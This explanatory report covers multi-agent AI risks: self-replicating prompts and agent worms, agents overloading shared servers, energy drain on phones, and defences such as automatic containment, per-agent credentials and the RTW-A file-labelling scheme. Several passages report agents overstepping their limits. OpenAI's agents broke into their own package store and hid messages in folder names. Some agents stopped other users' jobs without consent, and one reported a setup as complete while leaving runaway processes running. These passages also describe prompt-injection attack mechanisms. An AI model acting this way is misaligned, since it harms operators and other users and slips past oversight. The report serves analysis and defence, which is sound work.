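It is less certain whose agents they were. Transluce linked at least some of the earlier activity on urlquery.net to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. It did not confidently attribute the American and Canadian attempts to the company, but called the tactics "consistent with" activity it had attributed to OpenAI from around the same time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026). The researchers had traces from the two web services but lacked the agents' own logs,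 so they could see what the agents requested and had to infer why.

None of this is contagion, because the agents came from outside and a single agent with the same task could have sent the same SQL injection. The number of agents matters more for the load they put on a public website, since 200,000 requests can slow a small server even if every request is harmless.

### How an actual spread would look

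Several agencies can suffer breaches in the same month without any of them infecting another. If one intrusion takes three hours, a hacker needs a full day to break into eight agencies one at a time, but could break into all eight within three hours by running eight copies of a tool at once. The same attack will tend to work on agencies with the same unpatched software, just as copies of one model make the same mistake. If several agencies share a system, a single break-in to that system affects them all.

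To show that malware had spread between agencies, investigators would need evidence that a captured machine at one agency infected a machine at another, which then attacked a third. They would also have to rule out that a person directed each step. The test for a self-replicating prompt is the same as on Moltbook, with agencies' assistants in place of the site's agents.

No agency has published evidence of either kind. The FBI lists functions of Artex that range from exploring a target to stealing its data, but it does not list copying itself to a victim's machine. An attacker could add that function, but Artex relies on outside models, so each copy would need to connect to one, and defenders could look for that traffic. The Toronto researchers designed their worm to avoid this weakness by carrying its own model.

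The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because agencies often keep details of breaches secret and the logs that would show an attack's origin may be incomplete. CISA, which would probably lead an investigation in the United States, has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, AsiaOne reports. A prompt would be harder to trace than a worm because it may leave a few sentences in an email archive rather than a malicious program.

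### Cutting off infected machines automatically

The FBI advises organisations to automate basic containment. When a system detects an attack, it should immediately cancel stolen credentials and isolate the affected machines, and staff should review the incident afterwards. If an attacker can gain privileged access in three hours, a team that reads the alert the next morning will be too late to prevent it.

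Containment also lowers R if an attack can spread by itself. Suppose each infected machine infects 0.3 others an hour while it stays connected. If staff take ten hours to isolate each machine, R = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the outbreak grows. If software isolates each one after two hours, R = 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. At this rate, isolating machines within 3 hours and 20 minutes keeps R below 1. A worm as fast as WannaCry would leave very little time.

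Isolation works only after someone detects the infection, though, and a self-replicating prompt may set off no alarm, because it can spread through emails that an assistant has permission to send. Cancelling the assistant's credentials would stop it from sending more, but the prompt would remain in the inboxes it had reached.

Automatic containment can also cause damage. In 2017 some NHS trusts lost services because they had disconnected healthy systems, and during the Amazon outage of 2025 an automatic failover removed working machines. An attacker who knew what triggered isolation might set it off on purpose, for instance to take a benefits office offline. The FBI's approach, in which software acts first and people review afterwards, suits an office computer better than a hospital's patient records or an emergency call centre. CISA recommends that organisations test and approve their containment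 measures in advance and decide who may use them. For a hospital, that would include deciding which machines must stay connected even when they may be infected, and how staff would treat patients if the rest went offline.

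## Can agents use up servers, money and other shared resources?

A service can fail without an infection or an attacker if too many agents use it at once. Each agent gets the full benefit of its own requests, but each request slows the service for everyone. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, after the example of villagers who ruin a shared pasture by each adding more cows.

### Nine agents and one server

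Suppose nine people each have an agent, and the agents share a server. The server answers more slowly as it receives more requests, and a late answer is worth less. Each request is worth 90 cents, minus one cent for every request the nine agents send per minute in total.

If each agent sends 5 requests a minute, the total is 45 and each request is worth 45 cents. Each owner gains $2.25 a minute (5 × 45 cents), which is the best the group can do.

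Now one agent sends a sixth request. The value of each request drops to 44 cents, but that agent's owner gets 6 × 44 cents = $2.64, a gain of 39 cents. The other eight owners lose 5 cents each, or 40 cents in total, so the group is a cent worse off. The other agents can make the same calculation, and they all keep adding requests until each sends 9 a minute. At that point, a tenth request would reduce its owner's total. Each request is then worth 9 cents and each owner gets 81 cents, 64% less than when each agent sent five.

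The loss grows as more agents share the server. With 29 agents, each ends up sending 3 requests a minute, and all the owners together get $2.61 instead of a possible $20.25. A fee of 40 cents per request, which is what the sixth request cost the other owners, would make nine agents stop at 5 requests a minute each. A single agent acting for all nine people would also stop at 5 per person, because it would take into account the delays to all of them.

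Real servers give less warning than this one, because delays barely change while a server is half empty and rise steeply when it is nearly full.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents flooded a shared system by accident. They had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how alike agents are. For example, when 30 copies of one model started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

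Similar agents can also leave capacity unused by all asking for the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running Google's Gemini completed 5.0 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, which had no meaning but gave the agents a reason to choose differently. It rose only to 5.5 when all nine received the same number. The numbers did not help Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

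### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares runs in which a single coordinator served all the users with runs in which each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could usually message one another. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, each with too little of something to satisfy everyone. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second is for Claude Sonnet 5.

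| Setting | What the users compete for | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of released code, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
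| Clinic | Appointments in a full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order, restaurant reservation or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the teams' rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Agents that could not exchange messages did far worse in the research lab, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible result.

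The lab is the case most similar to the nine agents and their server, but its teams also failed in ways other than asking for too much. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. The team had to drop about two thirds of the work, but no agent was responsible for choosing what to drop. Many agents also never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The low scores of large teams were also closely associated with money spent on jobs that never finished.

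Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the interference freed money for more valuable work.

Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order often paid before it had read someone's request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was nearly always sent to that agent, but was in its context at the time of payment in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the software.

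More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Both groups could read shared patient notes. Many agents offered urgent patients a later appointment rather than move a routine one. Telling them to book urgent patients the same day, along with related instructions, raised the success rate to 95%. This habit of the model therefore caused much of the clinic's failures, more than competition between users did.

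The coordinator also has the advantage of seeing every request and favouring nobody, which would be hard to reproduce outside a test. Colleagues might accept such an arrangement, but rival companies would be unlikely to hand their plans to one agent. A team can keep some of this advantage by adding a leader. In the lab, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a leader told to rank jobs by value, but the largest teams did not.

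### Agents that keep answering each other

Two agents can waste money by messaging each other endlessly, even if they aren't competing for anything. *Allen* (2025), a design for multi-agent systems, lets the sender of a message mark whether it needs a reply. If both agents keep marking their messages as needing one, the conversation never ends. People usually get bored or leave, but an agent needs a rule for when to stop.

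The cost of a conversation can grow faster than its length, because an agent may reread all of it before each reply. If every message adds 500 tokens, the hundredth reply requires reading about 50,000. A hundred messages require reading about 2.5 million tokens in total, and a thousand require about 250 million, a hundred times as many. Systems that shorten old conversations, or charge less for text the model has recently read, reduce the cost.

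In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to start such loops on purpose. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, then let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher told two agents to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a further question, though the researcher owned neither agent. Without being asked, the agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other.

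The two versions of *Agents of Chaos* differ on how long this exchange lasted. The first reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. The later version, which links to the agents' logs, reports about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents switched off their own scheduled replies. The hour is more credible. According to the project page (Shapira, 2026), the study ended on 17 February, nine days after the exchange began, so the nine-day figure may be based on an assumption that the agents were still talking. Either way, the cost was trivial, since 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents at $10 per million.

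An agent caused a longer-lasting problem after an ordinary request to keep a file's timestamp current and watch for changes. It started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. It could explain why ten such pairs would waste resources, but it left the first pair running. Such programs use no tokens, so they would not show up on an AI bill.

Much larger loops can happen by accident. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision*, a small developer's account of its own mistake, describes one that ran for six hours on 9 May 2026. The developer had a rule that whenever a worker agent reported progress, another agent should acknowledge it and assign the next step. The agents had no signal that the work was finished, and they used about 1.19 billion tokens, nearly 20,000 times as many as the loop in the study. The figure comes from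 the developer's own counters and nobody else has checked it, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Attacks that keep agents busy

An attacker can exhaust an agent's resources, sometimes with very little skill. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent an agent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. The agent had not warned its owner that storage was filling up.

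*CORBA* (2025) describes an attack in which a self-replicating prompt spreads through a whole team of agents. One instruction keeps an agent busy with pointless repetition, and another makes it pass the prompt to its neighbours. The team stops doing its job without any agent leaking a file or running a harmful command.

*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that harmless-looking instructions often trigger such attacks, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not stop them. It also reports that the attack can paralyse teams with many different layouts. *CORBA* defines the attack as one that eventually blocks every agent the message can reach, but this happens only if every agent obeys and passes the message on. If some ignore it, the spread depends on the reproduction number, as with any other prompt that spreads. Limiting the steps an agent may take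 for one message would also free the agent eventually, whether the loop began as an attack or as an accident like Mumega's.

### How OpenAI's package store went down

OpenAI's package store, where its agents later planned their attack on Hugging Face, failed late on 4 July 2026 because the agents sent it too much traffic. They all relied on the store to install software.

According to OpenAI, agents working on a hacking test had also broken into the store, gaining administrator access on 26 June. They created accounts for themselves and installed scripts that let them run commands on it. The test and the heavy traffic continued after the security alert of 27 June.

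After the store failed, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. The engineers who responded found an unauthorised account and the agents' scripts, and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the store offline that day and revoked the agents' logins. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, without the shared login and with the route to administrator access blocked. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Two days later, agents were leaving one another messages again, this time in folder names.

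The outage looks like an accident, although the break-in was deliberate. Both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues blame the volume of activity, and neither describes any agent trying to crash the store. Neither has published the number of requests, so we can't tell how many agents it took to cause the outage.

OpenAI discovered the attack only when it investigated the accidental outage and found that the agents had held administrator access for nine days. A low limit on each agent's requests might have kept the store running, but the break-in might then have gone unnoticed for longer. Usage limits protect a service from overload, but operators still need to check what the agents are doing there.

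### Wikipedia and GitHub

Public websites have less control over who uses them. Much of their new load comes from crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Most crawlers are much simpler than agents, but they create the same commons problem, because each AI company benefits from the pages it copies while the website pays for the traffic.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. The foundation said the growth came largely from programs collecting images for AI models, not from human readers, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*. Crawlers also visit the bug tracker and code review site, according to the foundation's slides.

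Crawlers cost more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps popular pages in several data centres around the world to deliver them cheaply. People tend to read the same pages, but crawlers go through everything, including rarely read pages that have to come from the central data centre. According to figures quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*, bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

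That leaves less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. After former US president Jimmy Carter died, many people watched a long video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and some users had slow loading times for about an hour. According to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, Wikimedia is normally prepared for such peaks and blamed the scrapers. A reader commenting in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, agreed that badly behaved bots are a problem but argued that the Wikimedia Foundation's own failings may also be a major cause.

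There is better evidence about agents specifically from GitHub (2026), which wrote in April that development work done by agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025. Its graphs peak at 90 million merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted), 1.4 billion commits (saved changes) and 20 million new repositories a month. In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February, it was planning for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

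One pull request can involve a dozen systems, including storage, search, permissions and notifications. If one slows down, retries add to the load, as in the Amazon outage. GitHub's availability report for May 2026 lists nine incidents that degraded its service, and its report for August lists five. These figures do not show how many of the incidents were caused by agents. GitHub was also moving its systems to new infrastructure, which can cause failures too.

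GitHub's users have accounts, so it can limit or charge those who send too many requests, much like the 40-cent fee on the shared server. Wikipedia lets anyone read without an account, so its engineers have to block the worst crawlers as they appear. A website's operator often cannot tell an accident from an attack, because a flood of requests looks similar whether it comes from a badly written crawler, a criminal or agents hunting for a statistic, as happened at the US Department of Education's site in June. The difference shows once the site starts refusing requests, because a well-behaved program slows down while an attacker looks for a way around the limit. An agent that needs the answer to finish its task might also look for a way around it.

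## Could uncoordinated agents drain a phone's battery?

A phone's battery is a shared resource, like the server that nine agents overloaded in the earlier example. On a phone, though, one owner loses all the battery life, while each app's maker gains from every extra check its agent makes. Measurements of single agents suggest that ten agents, each running a model on the phone every five minutes, would together use about 42% of a full battery in a day. This is an estimate because nobody seems to have published a measurement of several independent agents on one phone.

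### Where the energy goes

A phone battery of 5,000 mAh, a common size, holds about 69 kilojoules (5 amp-hours × 3.85 volts × 3,600 seconds per hour). One per cent of that is about 690 joules, enough to run a one-watt lamp for eleven and a half minutes.

Running a model on the phone takes the most power. In *Tandem*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured about 9 watts on a OnePlus 13T while a 4-billion-parameter model chose an agent's next action. The phone drew about half a watt with the screen on and no model loaded.

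If the model runs on a company's server, the phone only has to exchange data with it, but this uses the radio. On a mobile network, the radio stays in a high-power state for several seconds after each exchange in case more data arrives. Ten short exchanges spread over an hour therefore use more energy than ten in a row. An idle phone also has to wake its main processor before an agent can do anything, and an agent that taps and scrolls through apps usually keeps the screen on.

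*AI models on phones*, a test by Greenspector, which sells energy-measuring tools, compares running a model on a server with running one on the phone. On a Samsung Galaxy S10, asking ChatGPT or Gemini five short questions over Wi-Fi used 3.2 to 3.3 mAh of battery charge. Running a model on the phone used 21 to 37 times as much for the same questions. At a typical battery voltage, that is about 9 joules for each answer from a server and 190 to 330 joules for each answer from the phone. These figures cover only the phone's battery, not the energy the server uses.

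The gap should be smaller on newer phones. Greenspector ran the models on the main processor (CPU) of the S10, a 2019 phone. Recent phones also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for AI models. Chen and colleagues measured how much energy above the phone's idle level an agent used to choose one action, such as a tap.

| Where the model ran | Time per step | Energy per step | Steps per 1% of a 5,000 mAh battery |
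|---|---|---|---|
| NPU, with the researchers' software (Tandem) | 1.2 s | 10.1 J | 69 |
| NPU, with standard software | 1.9 s | 15.1 J | 46 |
| Graphics processor, with standard software | 5.2 s | 33.0 J | 21 |
| CPU, with standard software | 21.2 s | 86.2 J | 8 |

The CPU draws less power than the NPU, about 5 watts instead of 9, but takes so much longer that each step uses over eight times as much energy. These steps were short, with about 650 input tokens and about 14 output tokens. Steps that include a screenshot take several times as long.

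### Ten agents and one battery

Suppose ten apps each have an agent that wakes the phone every five minutes, or 288 times a day, to check for messages, prices or deliveries. The agents' models run on servers. Assume for illustration that each check uses 10 joules, 8 to wake the processor and the radio and 2 for the agent's own work.

If the agents wake the phone at different times, they use 10 × 288 × 10 J = 28.8 kJ a day, or 42% of the battery. If all ten wake it together, each round uses 8 J for the shared wake-up plus 2 J per agent, or 28 J. The daily total is then 8.1 kJ, or 12% of the battery, and every agent still checks every five minutes.

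The saving from waking agents together depends on how much of the energy use they can share. If waking the phone took 2 joules and each agent's own work took 8, sharing the wake-up would reduce the total only to 34% of the battery. Agents that run a model on the phone are closer to this case, because the model must work separately for each one. At the 10.1 joules per step that Chen and colleagues measured, ten such agents would use 29.1 kJ a day, and waking them together would save little of it.

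A loaded model also uses energy while idle. With the screen off, the OnePlus drew 0.25 watts without a model and 0.76 watts with one loaded, because the software kept the NPU ready. The app in the study unloaded the model after five idle minutes, but an agent that ran a check slightly more often than every five minutes would keep it loaded all day. Keeping it loaded for five minutes would use about 150 extra joules, fifteen times as much as the check itself.

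| What runs all day | Energy per day | Share of a 5,000 mAh battery |
|---|---|---|
| The phone alone, with its screen off | 21.6 kJ | 31% |
| Ten agents using servers, waking separately (illustrative) | 28.8 kJ | 42% |
| Ten agents using servers, waking together (illustrative) | 8.1 kJ | 12% |
| Ten agents using the phone's NPU, one step per check | 29.1 kJ | 42% |
| Extra standby power for a loaded model | 44.1 kJ | 64% |

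A phone with ten agents on its NPU and a model always loaded would run out of battery in under 18 hours, even if nobody touched it. Better software can prevent most of the standby drain. Tandem keeps the model in memory but lets the NPU power down after three seconds without work. This cut standby power to 0.22 watts, about the same as with no model loaded, and a request after a 30-second pause took only 21 milliseconds longer. By the same arithmetic, a phone using Tandem would have between a quarter and a third of its charge left after a day.

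The result depends heavily on how often the agents check and how much they do each time. If each of the ten agents ran one step every half hour, together they would use about 7% of the battery a day. If each check took five steps instead of one, the model's work would use five times as much energy.

Ten agents could also use more than ten times as much energy as one. Tandem saves work by storing the model's state after it reads the parts of a prompt that stay the same from step to step. These are mainly the agent's fixed rules, which make up about half of a typical prompt. Ten agents would each have different rules. If they took turns and the model had to reread about 320 tokens of rules each time, each step would take roughly 0.4 seconds longer and use nearly 4 more joules. The software can store several states, so a system designed for many agents could avoid some of this rereading.

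Memory also limits how many apps can run their own model. The model in the study has about 2.9 gigabytes of weights, so ten apps with separate copies would need about 29 gigabytes, but the phone has 16. It would have to keep unloading one copy to make room for the next, and starting one took about 9 seconds. Sharing a single model among the apps would avoid this.

Engineers have begun to work on scheduling. *Agent.xpu* (2025) proposes a system that separates background work from requests a user is waiting for, and runs both on one chip. It notes that earlier efforts to speed up models on personal devices had concentrated on isolated tasks. The energy measurements from 2026 still do.

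### What an errand costs

Agents that run only when their owner asks for something are much less of a problem. Chen and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 real tasks in 17 apps, with a limit of 20 steps per task. With Tandem, the whole phone, including the screen and the apps, used 20.1 joules per step, compared with 25.2 with the standard software. At Tandem's rate, a task that took all 20 steps would use only about 400 joules, or 0.6% of a 5,000 mAh battery.

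*UIAnchor* (2026) reports much higher figures for a Google Pixel 7. An agent with a 4-billion-parameter model used 700 to 800 joules, and agents with a 7-billion-parameter model used 1,050 to 1,680. The paper does not specify whether these figures are for one step or a whole task, but one step seems more likely. The smaller model processed input at about 7 tokens a second on that phone, so the roughly 1,400 input tokens in a step would take more than three minutes. Using 700 joules in that time would require about 3.5 watts, which is plausible for a phone. The smaller model's figures also barely rise between easy and hard tasks, although hard tasks normally take more steps.

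If so, a ten-step errand would use more than 10% of a 5,000 mAh battery on the Pixel and about 0.3% on the OnePlus. An estimate of how badly agents drain a phone's battery is therefore of little use unless it specifies the phone, chip and software.

An agent can also become faster without a proportional saving in energy. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, Dong and Jiang (2026) cut the time per step on a Xiaomi 17 from 34.8 to 5.2 seconds. Writing one token on the phone's NPU took as long as reading 46 to 82 tokens, depending on the software, so they had the model pick a letter from a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning and the action in full.

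Writing fewer tokens should save energy as well as time. But in about a quarter of decisions, the phone acts immediately on the model's first choice, while the model may keep checking it in the background. This makes the agent faster without reducing the model's work. Dong and Jiang measured time but not energy, and left energy use and heat over long periods to future work.

Their agent also completed only 38% of the easy tasks in a standard test and 7% of the harder ones. An agent that fails can easily use as much energy as one that succeeds, and the owner may then ask it to try again.

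### Stopping agents that are going to fail

The best figures on energy wasted by failing agents come from *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the browser company Brave that ran agents on a laptop, a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip. One agent tried to fix 500 real software bugs and failed on 406. A failed attempt used 3.0 watt-hours on average and a successful one 1.5, so failures used about 90% of the energy. Three watt-hours is 3% of a large laptop battery but would be 16% of a 5,000 mAh phone battery.

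AgentStop is a small program that predicts whether a run will fail and ends it if failure looks likely enough. It predicts this from signs the model already produces as it runs: how unsure the model was of its least certain tokens, how much it wrote at each step, and how much it repeated from the step before. Each prediction uses less than a hundredth of a milliwatt-hour, a tiny fraction of the energy used by a step.

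The predictions are only moderately accurate. Given one run that will fail and one that will succeed, the program ranks the failing run as more likely to fail about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still saves energy because failed runs use so much of it. *AgentStop*, Brave's summary of the study, reports that the program cut wasted energy by about 19% on the programming tasks and lost about 3% of the successful runs. On two sets of web research questions, it cut wasted energy by 22% and 23% and lost under 2% of the successful runs.

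Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy already spent on it. A simple limit on the number of steps avoids some of this risk. In the programming test, the agent could take up to 100 steps, but no run succeeded after step 60. A cap at 60 would therefore have saved energy without losing any correct answers. Pham and colleagues left the later steps out of their calculations so that those steps wouldn't inflate AgentStop's savings.

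These savings may not carry over to phones. Pham and colleagues calculated them from recorded runs of models with 30 billion parameters, which need about 24 gigabytes of memory. When they tried a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which would fit on a phone much more easily, AgentStop did no better than simpler rules. The small model wasted less energy per failure, about 98 milliwatt-hours on the harder research questions compared with 352 for the large one.

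Pham and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work. They suggest that a separate predictor for each agent might miss signs that appear only in how the agents interact. For example, two agents that keep answering each other might each appear to be making progress. AgentStop also isn't designed to prevent agents from successfully completing unnecessary tasks. An agent that checks for a parcel every five minutes and correctly reports no change completes its task each time, but the checks could still drain the battery.

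### An agent that saves power

Agents can also reduce a phone's energy use. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android app that adjusts 18 settings to suit what the owner is doing. It might lower the screen's refresh rate while they read the news, but keep GPS accurate while they navigate. A chain of agents identifies the activity, proposes settings, checks them against safety rules and applies them. A OnePlus Ace 5 used 38.8% less energy with the app than with Android's default settings. Android's Battery Saver saved 4.6%.

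A simpler version with one agent and no safety check saved even more, 48.4%, but did so by making the phone less useful. It forced the screen to minimum brightness and turned off GPS when the owner needed it. Of its actions, 12.5% broke a safety rule, compared with 0.6% for the full system. An agent told only to save power will probably make this kind of mistake.

PowerLens itself used little energy. Each decision requires four calls to a Google model on a server and uses about 0.4 mAh, or 5.5 joules. At about 80 decisions a day, that is 0.5% of the phone's battery. Feng and colleagues measured this while a social media app was already in use, so the processor, screen and radio were awake anyway. The result is therefore a rough guide to the energy an agent uses when it shares a wake-up. Each call used about 1.4 joules, close to the 2 joules in the illustrative example.

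The evidence that owners would like the result is weaker. Feng and colleagues used another AI model to write preferences for five invented users, then scored PowerLens against those preferences. Ten real people used it for two weeks, and eight thought their battery lasted longer, but there was no comparison group. Installing PowerLens requires root access, which removes some of Android's normal protections, so most owners are unlikely to try it.

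PowerLens could also misclassify another agent's changes as the owner's. It treats any change it did not make as the owner's choice and leaves that setting alone until the owner switches to another app. If another agent turned the brightness up to read a barcode, PowerLens would leave the screen bright. After a few repetitions, it might store the high brightness as a lasting preference. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the system detects the owner's choices. Two of its settings, the limit on background processes and automatic syncing, could also restrict other agents or interrupt their work.

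### Would Android or iOS stop the drain?

Phones already restrict what apps do in the background. As Feng and colleagues describe, Android sorts apps into five groups by how recently people have used them, and more strictly limits the scheduled work and network access of apps they seldom open. A separate mode called Doze restricts background activity when the phone is idle. Apple's iOS also controls when apps may refresh in the background, and owners can turn off refreshing for each app.

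These limits would probably stop ten rarely used apps from waking an idle phone every five minutes all day. They may do less to restrain agents that people rely on, because an agent used every day would be in one of the less restricted groups, however wasteful its checks were. According to Google's *Keep Adaptive Battery & battery optimization on*, a help page for Pixel phones, the battery-saving system may reduce performance and delay notifications. An owner who wants an agent to report a price change at once therefore has a reason to exempt it, and the settings allow this. However, Android warns owners when an app causes abnormal battery drain.

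Agents built into the phone are the largest uncertainty. Google's page says battery optimization isn't available for "some essential services", but it doesn't list them or mention agents. If a phone's own assistant counts as essential, the limits on ordinary apps may not apply to it, and its energy use would depend mostly on how well the phone's maker designed it.

A built-in assistant could also solve much of the coordination problem. Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) describes AppFunctions, an experimental Android feature that lets apps offer their functions to Google's Gemini agent. Gemini could then check ten apps in one session, instead of ten separate agents each waking the phone. Huawei's Celia might save less power, because it relies on agents inside other apps, and each of those may run its own model.

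It is unclear which phones sold in 2026 run several independent agents at once, and whether the operating system, the phone's maker or each app decides when they run. If each app decides, its developer has little reason to make it wait for the others, because the phone's owner sees the faster response but may not know which app used the battery. A scheduler in the operating system could make agents wait for a shared wake-up and give each app a daily energy budget.

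### Making a model work longer on purpose

An attacker may be able to drain a phone without controlling its agent, by sending text that makes the model write a very long answer or take many unnecessary steps. If the model ran on the phone continuously at 9 watts, it would empty a full 5,000 mAh battery in a little over two hours. Heat would slow the drain somewhat. After ten minutes of constant work without cooling, Tandem's steps took about a fifth longer than at the start.

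Limiting the length of incoming messages would protect the battery only partly, because a short message can lead to a long answer and a model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. Limiting how much the model may write, or how many steps it may take per message, would do more. A step limit also helps when agents get stuck in a loop.

An agent that manages the battery is another possible target, since it reads the screen and can change the phone's settings. Feng and colleagues tested one such agent, PowerLens, with hostile instructions, such as an order to disable every service regardless of the consequences. The share of its actions that broke a rule was 24.5% without safety checks and 1.6% with all of them on. The rules protect functions such as GPS during navigation, but the test did not measure whether an attacker could make PowerLens waste power by keeping the screen bright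 and the processor fast.

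## What stops a failure or an infection from spreading?

A limit on the steps an agent may take protects a phone's battery, and it also leaves a faulty or infected agent less time to affect others. Such measures are easier to compare if the formula for the reproduction number, R, includes time:

R = contacts per hour × chance of affecting each contact × hours until someone fixes the agent

Suppose an infected agent writes to 2 others an hour, each has a 30% chance of catching the infection, and someone cleans the agent after 5 hours. The agent then infects R = 2 × 0.3 × 5 = 3 others on average, and the infection spreads. To stop it with a single measure, a company would have to cut one of these numbers by more than two thirds. Cutting all three by a third would also be enough, since 3 × (2/3)³ = 0.89. Three mediocre defences can therefore stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone,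 provided they don't all fail together.

### Fewer contacts

In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, recommends limiting agents to the channels meant for them, letting them reach only approved network addresses, and giving each run its own temporary infrastructure where possible.

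Shared credentials create unplanned contact between agents, because one login can give many of them access to the same place. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. The operator keeps a register of these and refuses access to any agent or key not on it. Separate keys also let an operator cut off one agent without locking out the rest.

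Closing one link may not be enough, because agents sometimes look for another. Nolan reports that when moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Removing the package store's shared login did not stop OpenAI's agents from leaving messages there. On 20 July OpenAI's staff disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages, and the company later removed the store from the agents' research environment.

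Cutting off messages does not clean agents that are already infected. In a test in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, switching off an agent's messaging stopped a self-replicating prompt from spreading, but the prompt stayed in the agent's files. When file writing was switched off instead, the prompt spread but did not persist. Only switching off messaging and file writing together prevented both spread and persistence, but an agent that can't send messages or save files is of little use.

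### Keeping outside text away from an agent's powers

The chance of infection per contact depends on what an agent is allowed to do after it reads a stranger's text. Restricting permissions helps only if the restrictions block the actions that spread the infection. In the AgentWorm tests, limits on commands hardly slowed the worm, while a sandbox stopped it completely.

Another option is to mark where text came from, but a model may ignore the marks. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a May 2026 study, therefore puts both the marking and the enforcement in the software around the model. Its defence, RTW-A, uses four rules to break a chain of three events: outside text gets into a file, the agent later loads that file into its context, and the agent then does something risky, such as messaging another agent.

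- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only an administrator can, through a signed update.
- The software labels every file that outside text has influenced, and refuses to load it into the agent's context while the agent has risky powers. An ordinary program may still check the file and report, for example, an error code.
- The agent may propose notes for its long-term memory, but the software admits only entries with a fixed format, an approved source and an expiry date. A free-form instruction about what to do in future does not fit the format.
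- After reading anything from outside, the agent may summarise or classify it, but needs approval to run commands, send messages or change its memory. It regains these powers once its context has been cleared or a check outside the model has passed.

Without the RTW-A defence, the attack spread along chains of three agents on each of three agent programs, and from one program to another, without help after the first message. RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three programs, did not say how many trials they ran, and reported no attacks designed to get around it. The lack of such tests matters because the AgentWorm researchers got past a package scanner by adapting their attack.

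The study also proves that no outside text can complete the chain under RTW-A. If the text is in a file, the software refuses to load the file, and if it arrives directly, the software refuses the risky actions that would follow. The proof holds only if the software detects every such read and every risky action, and never loses a label. An agent with direct access to the disk could bypass the software. The proof also assumes that the software always refuses, but in practice a person may approve a risky action, possibly by mistake.

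The researchers have not yet published measurements of how much RTW-A slows agents down. They report that agents went on handling requests, updating their memory and sending messages as usual. But the fourth rule looks likely to slow down agents that work together. Ana's email is outside text to Ben's agent, so after reading it the agent could not reply or buy a train ticket until Ben approved, or until a separate program had extracted something harmless, such as a date in a fixed format. In a team of agents that mostly read one another's messages, nearly every step from one agent to the next would need approval or this kind of extraction. RTW-A would probably do little to slow an agent that works alone on its owner's files.

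### When people have to approve

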